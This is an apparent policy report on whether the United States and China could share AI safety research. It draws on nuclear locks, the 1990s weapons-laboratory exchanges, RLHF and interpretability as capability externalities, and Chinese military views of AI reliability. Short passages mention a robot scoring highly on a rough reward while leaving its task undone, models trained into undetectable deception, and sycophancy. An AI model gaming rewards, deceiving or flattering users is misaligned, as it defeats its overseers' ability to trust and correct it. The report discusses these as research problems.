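Several people in Washington have called for a "permissive action link for AI". One of them, Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, served on the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and which reported in 2021. The commission was interested in built-in features that would keep unauthorised people from operating AI weapons or changing how they behave.

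A literal version of this lock for AI would be simple to explain and easy to share. For example, an AI-enabled weapon could be built not to fire until two people had entered separate keys. But the lock would address only a narrow part of the problem. A permissive action link (PAL) prevents unauthorised use of a working weapon, while AI safety researchers mostly worry about systems that fail under authorised use, because the system misreads a situation or pursues something its operators did not intend. The lock would not prevent these failures once an authorised officer had entered the code.

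Locks also suit bombs better than software. A thief with a stolen warhead has only one, which tampering ruins, but a thief with a stolen model can copy it and keep trying to break the lock on the copies. If the lock is only a piece of code beside the model, the thief can run the model without it. A lock in the computer chip would be harder to remove, but the recipient would then depend on the chip's maker.

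Ding's distinction is still useful for sorting AI safety techniques. Some techniques are separate from the model and can be shared as concepts. Two countries could agree that a person must approve certain actions, or that a weapon should hand control back to its operator in unfamiliar conditions, and each could carry this out in its own way. A detector for unfamiliar conditions is not simple enough to share with a rival, because building one requires knowledge of how the model was trained and where it fails. A diplomat might still put both the rule and the detector on the agenda as "reliability".

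Training methods are closely tied to the whole model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that get better ratings. Developers can use this method to teach any values, or simply to make the model more useful. Tests fall in between. Explaining that a model should be tested for its ability to help with cyberattacks reveals very little, but RAND warns that the test itself could help train a model to carry them out.

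Ding's theory implies that cooperation has to come before rivals share techniques that are closely tied to the model. RAND advises Americans to start meeting Chinese experts now so that they can share more later, and it prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reports, which are less likely to reveal technical secrets. But the Russian exchange grew out of scientists measuring explosions and working in each other's laboratories, and people who have only compared reporting rules may not learn to trust each other with anything harder.

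One argument for worrying less about leaks is that skilled Chinese researchers will probably find most of the same techniques eventually. RAND concedes this but replies that a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. The early nuclear record also supports worrying less. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that even the secrecy of the wartime bomb project did not keep out Soviet spies, and that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate.

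Risk compensation may be a bigger problem with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because an army that trusts its AI will use it every day, while a state keeps nuclear weapons in reserve and hopes never to use them. RAND compares the problem to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster, and suggests that China might put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems, where a failure could start a crisis. Hatz describes a 2022 model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is worse when the rivals are closely matched. The same objection applies to an army's own safety research, but nobody proposes that armies stop doing it.

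Hatz accepts that AI is far more general than nuclear weapons but thinks the comparison is still worth making, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. The PAL is a fair example, since it seems a poor model for most technical safety research but a good one for publishing simple safeguards.

Even a simple safeguard would have to overcome the fear that troubled Pakistan. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it made for the Chinese market contained backdoors. Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials who suspect an ordinary commercial chip are unlikely to accept an American lock for a weapon. They could build their own from a published design, but nobody outside China would know whether the army had switched it on.

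## The US–China nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for permissive action links (PALs) from the early 1980s onward, and American officials always refused. In 1994, however, the two countries began a more limited kind of cooperation, in which scientists from their weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material and checking compliance with arms control agreements. American officials chose the topics and supervised the contacts. Horowitz and Scharre later suggested similar limits for cooperation on AI. The programme collapsed after five years amid an American scandal about Chinese spying.

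Much of the detail about the exchanges comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and pressed for them. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, argues that the exchanges were the right course and that Americans exaggerated the theft. He is defending his own laboratory and project, so his account needs checking against others.

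### How the scientists met

In July 1978 twelve Chinese scientists spent two days at Los Alamos during a tour of American laboratories. One of them, the physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a lecture about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. He had known a Los Alamos physicist, Ray Nix, since 1964, when both were young researchers in Copenhagen. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang was close to the founders of the Chinese bomb programme.

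Over the next sixteen years Yang arranged visits in both directions. Harold Agnew, who had proposed the American lock and had by then left Los Alamos, walked through the tunnels at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. In 1988 Yang brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. John Hopkins, who ran the weapons programme at Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur in 1990 with four companions. Three of them worked on foreign intelligence, and Hecker writes that the hosts knew it. Hopkins later told an interviewer for Los Alamos National Laboratory that Fudan's physics department was a major source of physicists for the Chinese weapons programme.

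Hecker's laboratory had helped Russian weapons institutes keep their plutonium and uranium safe after the Soviet Union broke up, and he also went to find out whether China's were at similar risk. On his first trip, in March 1994, he found security lax or missing at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre in Beijing.

In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, at Mianyang in Sichuan province. The buildings were primitive, and some were hidden in the hills because the builders feared Soviet bombing. The hosts spoke candidly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and said they wanted a few more nuclear tests before signing a test ban. They did not mention that the academy was conducting a test at Lop Nur that week. According to a recent history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, the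 test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead.

### Choosing the topics

Before the Americans left, their hosts drew up a list of eight areas for joint work. Five were in physics and computing: accelerators, lasers and fusion, shock waves, computational physics, and neutron scattering. The others were environmental research, safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, and turning laboratory technology into commercial products. Hecker recommended to the US Department of Energy that the two sides begin with scientific research, civilian uses for defence laboratories, nonproliferation, and the safety of nuclear weapons. He put research first because it is "always the best place to start to build trust".

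But the physics on the list was also useful to weapons designers. Shock-wave research, for example, shows how metal behaves when explosives compress it, as they do at the start of a nuclear detonation. Laser fusion reproduces, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear weapon. Countries that stop nuclear testing, as China was about to do, need this science to judge whether their old warheads still work.

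The State Department chose a narrower programme. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a senior official there, asked the Department of Energy to set up exchanges that would at first cover only arms control and nonproliferation, with other topics considered case by case. Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories, describes the oversight in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). She and her colleagues had to coordinate their Chinese contacts with a group chaired by the State Department and drawn from six parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Neither side sent officials to the exchanges. Each country paid its own share, whereas the United States had been sending money to Russia's laboratories.

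According to Hecker, most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. He found the process stifling and could not follow up the research ideas from Mianyang. He hoped success in the permitted areas would persuade officials to allow the rest.

The Chinese also set limits. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries record the ground tremors from mining, so that experts monitoring a test ban could tell a mine blast from a bomb. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the size of its past explosions. The academy at Mianyang also declined, saying the work was outside its remit.

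### Results of the programme

Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. At an August 1997 workshop in Beijing, American scientists explained how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear goods companies may export. Eighteen people from the academy traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. Prindle reports that the American embassy valued the meeting as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. The two sides also drafted a glossary of terms for nuclear-material security, the kind of shared vocabulary that states have lacked in cyberspace.

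The main project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The scientists equipped a vault containing real nuclear material to show Chinese officials how to protect it. Sensors monitored the vault, a computer displayed entries and alarms, and instruments measured the material so that staff could check their records. One instrument, a neutron coincidence counter, can measure the material without anyone opening the container. A splitting nucleus releases several neutrons at once, so the rate at which neutrons arrive together indicates how much material is inside. The Americans supplied the sensors, the display computer and the accounting software, and the Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments.

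Like the equipment that Washington later gave Pakistan, this technology could make theft harder without helping anyone design a warhead.

The Americans learned a great deal about China's weapons establishment, but mostly from informal visits rather than the approved projects. Danny Stillman, who had run the Los Alamos division that analysed foreign nuclear programmes, visited China nine times between 1990 and 1999. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, *Washington Post*, 2001) reports that he collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese weapons scientists and briefed American intelligence officers after each trip. Yanliang Pan (*Foreign Service Journal*, 2026) adds that the United States later used what American visitors had learned about the test tunnels to estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

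Some Americans doubted that the United States had gained more than China. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that scientists naturally want to share everything and that the more advanced country has more to lose. Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican who had led a congressional investigation of China, thought the Chinese had mixed accurate information with disinformation.

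There is less evidence that the scientists' contacts changed Chinese policy. China issued new rules on nuclear exports during the week of the 1997 workshop, but it was already under strong pressure to do so. After a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets useful for enriching uranium, Washington demanded stricter controls before American companies could sell China reactors. Pan's account of that bargain suggests that trade was a stronger incentive than trust, although American experts then helped China write and enforce the rules.

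### China's request for locks

Agnew brought back the first Chinese request for PALs from his visit to Lop Nur. Department of Energy officials told him that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow the United States to share them. He called this very short-sighted.

On every trip, the Chinese again asked Stillman for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. They said splits in their army during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989 had shown them the danger of such use. They wanted older American models, which they said would make their bombs safer without endangering American ones. This was meant to address the American fear that a country with PAL technology could learn how to defeat the locks on American weapons. An older model would have revealed less than a new one, but it could still have shown Chinese engineers how American designers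 protected a circuit.

Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official at the time, recalled a "big debate" in Washington and thought the Chinese were sincere. The US government still refused, as Ding's theory would predict for weapons laboratories with so little experience of joint technical work.

Coll reports that after the American refusal, China had turned to Russia for PAL technology by the mid-1990s. Hecker and his colleagues wrote in 1994 only that Russia might have helped. The refusal protected the design of American locks, but it probably did not stop China from getting locks, and it left American scientists knowing less about how well China's locks worked.

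Officials also left the design of safer warheads out of the exchanges. Hecker's team suspected that Chinese weapons were not "one-point safe", meaning that accidentally setting off the explosive at one point might cause a nuclear blast. According to Zhang's history, China tested a device in July 1996 with explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. So China seems to have made this improvement without American help, though nobody knows whether help would have brought it sooner.

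### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, the most advanced American warhead, which submarines carry on Trident II missiles. Investigators suspected a leak from Los Alamos.

The matter remained secret until 1998, when a House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets when they hired it to launch their satellites. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a declassified version on 25 May, alleging that China had stolen information on the W88 and six other warheads.

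The *New York Times* had already reported on 6 March 1999 that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American. The mood in Congress was fierce. Cirincione (2000) quotes Senator Richard Shelby, who stood at the laboratory's gate and said of its lost secrets, "I would put a tourniquet on it."

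In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, mainly for copying files to a less secure computer. They never charged him with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker has little sympathy for Lee, whose security violations he calls egregious, but he notes that nobody has ever proved the spying allegations against Los Alamos.

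The *Times* editors published a long note about their coverage on 26 September 2000. Hecker dates it to January 2000, but the Congressional Record (2000), which quotes the note at length, gives the September date. The editors wrote that they could have "pushed harder to uncover weaknesses in the FBI case", but they defended much of the reporting. Some readers called the note a "non-apology apology", according to The Independent's *How The New York Times said sorry (and lost its reputation)*.

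The laboratory programme ended as American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists. The Chinese government broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

### Espionage and leakage

Cox's committee was right that China had stolen secrets. In April 1999 the American intelligence agencies completed their own damage assessment, which an outside panel led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed. The Congressional Research Service's *China* quotes the agencies' finding that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this "probably accelerated its program to develop future nuclear weapons".

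The committee went further and suggested that China would copy the American designs. According to Hecker, the Jeremiah panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs, and saw no sign yet that the theft had improved China's deployed missiles. Stanford University scholars also found factual errors in the Cox Report and called several of its conclusions unwarranted.

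Hecker and Chinese scientists argue that China built its arsenal mainly through its own work. At a dinner in the summer of 1999, Hu Side, a former head of the Mianyang academy, angrily told Stillman, "We did not need you." Other Chinese physicists told Stillman that they had begun designing smaller warheads in the 1970s and had finished once they had powerful enough computers. All these men had reputations to protect, and investigators dated the suspected W88 leak to between 1984 and 1988, which overlapped with Hecker's first years as director. But Hecker also accepts that the public evidence does not show how much China gained from the stolen information. The intelligence agencies' position, that theft sped up a capable programme, remains the best supported.

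The W88 theft predated the programme, which began in 1994, so it could not have happened through the exchanges. The committee nonetheless separately alleged, in a passage reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, that academy managers had visited American laboratories to collect intelligence and that their presence made it easier for China to target weapons scientists.

A case unrelated to Wen Ho Lee's supports the wider worry about scientific visits. Peter Lee, an American physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that on a 1985 trip to China he had given scientists there classified information about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. In May 1997 he lectured at the academy's Beijing institute on tracking submarines by radar. His lawyer said he wanted to help Chinese scientists and raise his standing in China. Neither disclosure was part of the official programme,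 but both show how friendly contact between experts can give away secrets without any plan to spy.

Hecker thinks the most valuable knowledge China gained was not secret. Chinese visitors wanted to see how American laboratories recruited people, chose problems and tied computer models to experiments. In his words, China was after the "how" rather than the "what". Much of this was tacit knowledge, which students and visiting researchers took home legally. The academy later rebuilt itself as a science-based laboratory on the American model and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Most of that growth came after the exchanges ended, so they can have contributed only a small part of it. Even so, a list of forbidden topics would not have stopped visitors from learning how a good laboratory works.

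### What the narrow scope cost

The restrictions kept the official programme away from warhead design, but they also limited it to a small part of its Chinese partners' work. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The rest could not easily meet Americans through the programme, and Hecker says the American laboratories lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons scientists. American and Russian scientists had started with basic research and moved on to more sensitive security work once they knew each other. It is uncertain whether the same would have happened with China, because Russia's laboratories were short of money and nearly equal to the American ones in knowledge, while China had more to learn.

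Supervision by six agencies, which restricted the programme to safeguards, also failed to protect it politically. It ended in a scandal over a leak that predated it. Members of Congress were unlikely to distinguish between a safeguards workshop and a stolen warhead design when the same laboratories were involved in both. The narrow scope may have helped the work recover afterwards, although the link between the weapons laboratories never did. By 2005 American laboratories were again demonstrating nuclear-material security at the civilian institute in Beijing, and they helped secure radioactive sources near the sites of the 2008 Olympics. China opened a national training centre for nuclear security in 2016 with American help.

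The reason was partly wounded pride. Many people in China believed the Cox Report, Hecker writes, and even friends and relatives of the country's leading weapons scientists began to doubt their achievements. When American officials tried to restart the exchanges, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then gave up.

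China's academy also began cooperating with Russian weapons institutes in the early 1990s. Judging by Russian publications, this work dealt mainly with the weapons-related science that Washington had excluded from its own exchanges with the academy. In June 2020 the academy's president sent the Russian laboratories medical supplies and a letter about their long and continuing cooperation.

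## Safety methods that made AI more capable: human feedback and interpretability

American officials could limit the Chinese laboratory exchanges to guarding nuclear material because a better vault alarm does not improve a warhead. AI safety research is harder to separate from work that improves the technology. A method that makes a model do what people ask also makes it a better product, and a finding about how models work can help someone design a faster one. A gain in an AI system's general ability that comes as a side effect of safety work is called a capability externality.

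*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways that capability gains from safety research could trouble a government that cooperates with a rival. Joint safety work might improve the best AI systems everywhere, which a government would regret if it wanted those systems to itself. Or it might improve the rival's systems more than the government's own, which is a differential advance. The first can happen without the second if both countries' models improve equally. The paper's example of a technique that also made AI more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research and is now a common part of training chatbots.

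### How a machine learns from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earned it. This works well in a video game, where the score can serve as the reward, but badly for a robot that should clean a table. It is hard to write a formula that measures how clean the table is from the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough formula, the robot may find a way to score highly while leaving the table dirty.

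Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, treated this as a safety problem. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and they connected it with the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that do not match human values. Instead of defining good behaviour, they had people judge it, in a loop with three steps:

1. The program acts. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
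2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score behaviour, so that the clips people prefer get higher scores.
3. The program trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's total scores for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

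exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance that a person will pick A, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, to allow for careless mistakes.

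The reward model saves a great deal of human labour because it can rate every move in thousands of hours of play, which no person could do. Contractors judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did, taking three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a formula.

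Human feedback improved capability from the start. On some tasks, a program that learned from human choices did better than one that learned from the task's true score, perhaps because people's judgments guided it better along the way. The method also let people teach a machine behaviour they could recognise but not specify or demonstrate, which is useful for much more than safety.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

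OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model it had trained to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. GPT-3 had learned a great deal from this text but followed instructions poorly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the version trained with human feedback, started telling the story. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, but their larger tests also showed that InstructGPT followed instructions better.

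The team, which included Christiano and Leike, hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

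The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 was given a few examples of good answers to copy. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. People who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors.

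The reinforcement learning behind these gains also took little computing, less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model. That made RLHF commercially attractive, because a small model that follows instructions costs far less to run than a huge one that does not. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

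RLHF made more of GPT-3's existing ability available to ordinary users but taught it little that was new. On standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, InstructGPT, the resulting model, at first did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. Some people would say RLHF made the model more useful rather than more capable, because it added few new skills, but a rival that learned the method would benefit either way.

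Ouyang and colleagues called the loss in performance an "alignment tax". They wanted it to be low because developers might otherwise leave their models unaligned. Companies readily adopt safety methods that barely reduce performance or that improve it, so the methods that spread furthest are also the most likely to help a competitor when research is shared.

### Whose preferences the model learns

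The reward model learns whatever preferences the raters express in their choices. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with a particular group of people rather than with human values in general.

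The values a model learns through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depend on which raters the developer hires. RAND therefore notes that RLHF could serve the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party as well as freedom and equality.

InstructGPT gave about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's when it was told to be toxic. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. It had become better at following users' instructions, including harmful ones, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that this made it easier to misuse.

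The objection to sharing reliability research therefore applies to RLHF too, because a Chinese model that follows its developer's intentions more closely is both less likely to cause an accident and more useful for military work.

### Human feedback in current training

Researchers soon found simpler ways to train models on human feedback. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several that do not need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Another method needs only a good or bad rating for each answer.

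By 2026 human feedback was one stage of training among several. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia trained its Super model. The model first learned from examples of good answers. It then went through reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, for instance on competitive programming problems, as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nvidia also trained specialised models, including one for alignment, and combined their skills in the final model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used RLHF on an earlier model to raise its scores on chat benchmarks, which has little to do with safety.

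*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Tencent followed a similar course with its large model. Tencent started with three million example instructions and then used reinforcement learning, first on science and mathematics and later on general instruction following.

Rewards that a computer can check do not need human judges, and safety research contributed less to their development. Christiano's idea therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of new progress than it used to. Developers still use it where no program can check the answer, as in ordinary conversation.

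### From induction heads to faster models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers need to see inside their models to deal with dangers such as deception. Training could unintentionally produce a deceptive model, and the deception would be hard to detect from outside.

Although interpretability seems safer to share than RLHF because it studies a model without changing it, RAND warns that interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers with less computing power, including Chinese companies under American export controls on chips. Readers can check RAND's claim against a series of papers that began at Anthropic in 2022.

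Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism they call an induction head, hoping that understanding the internal structure of language models would help with the models' safety problems. After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", this mechanism makes the word "sat" more likely. One component attaches to each word information about the word before it. A second component uses this to find where the current word appeared earlier, and raises the probability of the word that came next there. The mechanism works for any pair of words.

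Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models over the course of training and disabled individual components more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers presented it as preliminary.

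Induction heads are part of attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, which is the standard design for language models. Attention compares each word with every earlier word. This is powerful, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. An alternative, the state space model, reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, however, such models were clearly worse at language than Transformers.

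In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on Anthropic's work to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model must recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in a string. In the recall task, it sees letters paired with numbers and must give the number paired with a given letter. They then trained larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

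| Design | Induction task (% correct) | Recall task (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures that the older designs could not reliably retain a word that followed a particular event, and could not compare words across a text. They built H3 to do both. One part detects the event, another stores the word that follows, and a multiplication compares the stored information with the current word. H3 solved the artificial tasks and came close to the Transformer on real text.

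A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the pure Transformer, and hybrids of this kind produced text 2.4 times as fast. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so the attention layers explain most of the hybrid's accuracy. The improvement without attention, from 24.0 to 21.0, is better evidence for the value of the interpretability work.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), again including Fu and Dao, generalised H3. They chose test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", including induction and recall, and used them to decide which properties of attention to keep in a design that needed less computing. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's performance while using 20 per cent less computing. On very long texts, its core operation ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised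 version of attention.

Dao then worked with Albert Gu on Mamba, the design that reached industry. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) again used the induction task to show what earlier state space models could not do. Those models updated their running summary by the same rule at every word, so they could not select which information to keep. Mamba's rule depends on the current word, and its layout is partly taken from H3. A Mamba model with three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size, and Mamba produced text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

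In 2023 some safety researchers doubted that H3 and Hyena mattered much, because clever changes to network design often stop helping as models grow, but Mamba has remained useful in large models. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, which has 560 billion parameters, uses 57 Mamba layers and only seven attention layers. Tencent reports that it runs 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor, a pure Transformer. Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that its largest hybrid has five times the throughput of other leading open models at similar accuracy. Part of that gain comes from other savings, such as using only a tenth of the network's parameters for each word.

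RAND's claim is correct but limited. The designers of H3, Hyena and Mamba all credited research on induction heads, and Mamba reached a large Chinese company. It is much less certain that they needed that research. *Zoology* (2023) traces work on associative recall, the ability that the recall task tests, back to 1969, and researchers were testing neural networks on a version of it by 2014. State space models came from a separate line of work, and the amount of computation that attention requires gave the whole industry a reason to improve them. Fu's team or another would probably have found the weakness anyway. Anthropic's research gave researchers a reason to believe that these toy tasks mattered for real language, which may have saved some time.

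This line of research also gave designers a way to test ideas with little compute. *Zoology* uses the term "mechanistic design" for applying knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms to new architectures. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) set out six small tasks for this purpose, and *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) still used three tasks from that framework. The hypothesis is that a design's results on small tasks predict its performance at scale. If so, a developer with few chips can discard bad designs before paying for a large training run.

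Anthropic published its findings, American university researchers built on them, and Tencent's engineers cited Mamba in their own report. None of these steps required a joint project, so limits on what American and Chinese scientists could study together would not have prevented them.

### How far safety and capability overlap

These two cases do not show how often safety research also makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models to see how closely their scores on common safety tests followed their general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the tests, including those for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, closely followed both general capability and the amount of computing used in training. Scores on tests of social bias and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, followed capability much less. The paper uses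 the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

The study shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests, perhaps simply because they know more. Governments worry instead that safety research makes models more capable, which the study does not show. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare its safety and general ability. Ouyang and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-3. People much preferred the model trained with human feedback, but it scored lower on some academic tests.

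The correlation still matters for a joint project, because partners who judge their success by a test whose scores rise with general capability could report progress on safety when they have only built a stronger model.

*Safetywashing* recommends defining AI safety as research goals that are measurably distinct from general capability. Some safety researchers find this too restrictive because it would put a low value on methods that make models both safer and more useful, which developers may be most willing to adopt.

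### What makes a capability externality likely

A safety method is more likely to make AI more capable as a side effect if ordinary customers want the behaviour it produces. People will pay for a model that follows instructions and makes fewer things up, so developers had good reason to keep improving RLHF after it had served its safety purpose. Few customers would pay more for a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

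Whether safety work makes AI more capable also depends on how broadly it applies. RLHF changes how a model responds to almost any request, and induction heads seem to matter for much of what a model does with the text it is given. A filter for one dangerous subject affects far less. Similarly, a study of how models work in general can turn up facts that any designer can use, while a study of one failure, such as deception, is more likely to produce something that only safety researchers want. For that reason, some safety researchers have urged their colleagues to concentrate on models' values.

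A finding is also more likely to spread if someone can turn it into a test with a score, because developers are good at raising scores. Fu and colleagues used the induction and recall tasks to quickly see which designs were worth pursuing. Government tests of dangerous abilities raise a similar problem. Cost matters too, and almost any company that already had a large model could afford RLHF.

When a safety method also makes AI more capable, whether sharing it helps a rival catch up or pull ahead depends on what the rival already has. Chinese and American companies both use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, so explaining the basic method to either side would now change little. Sharing an unpublished improvement to it could help a rival much more.

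Gains in efficiency are harder to judge. If both countries adopt a design that runs twice as fast, the country with more chips keeps the same relative lead in computing. But the other country may now be able to run a model that it previously had too few chips to run, so the improvement could matter more to that country.

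## Reliability as a military advantage

Training AI on human feedback succeeded commercially because customers wanted systems that follow instructions, and armed forces want much the same. Failures are more serious in military use, where a targeting program that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship can kill people or start a war. Commanders therefore tend to hold back systems that fail unpredictably, so research that makes failures rarer or easier to foresee can bring more AI into military service.

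### What Chinese military writers say

Some of the best evidence that unreliability holds back a rival's army comes from Chinese authors writing for Chinese colleagues. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely analyses the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

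These authors generally expected AI to help China catch up with the American military or overtake it. Most also thought the United States was ahead, and many distrusted current AI. They complained that nobody could explain how a neural network reached its conclusions, and that an enemy could fool one with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Some feared that soldiers would rely too heavily on AI and escalate a conflict by accident. Bresnick concludes that soldiers who distrust a system are less likely to use it effectively "(or at all)".

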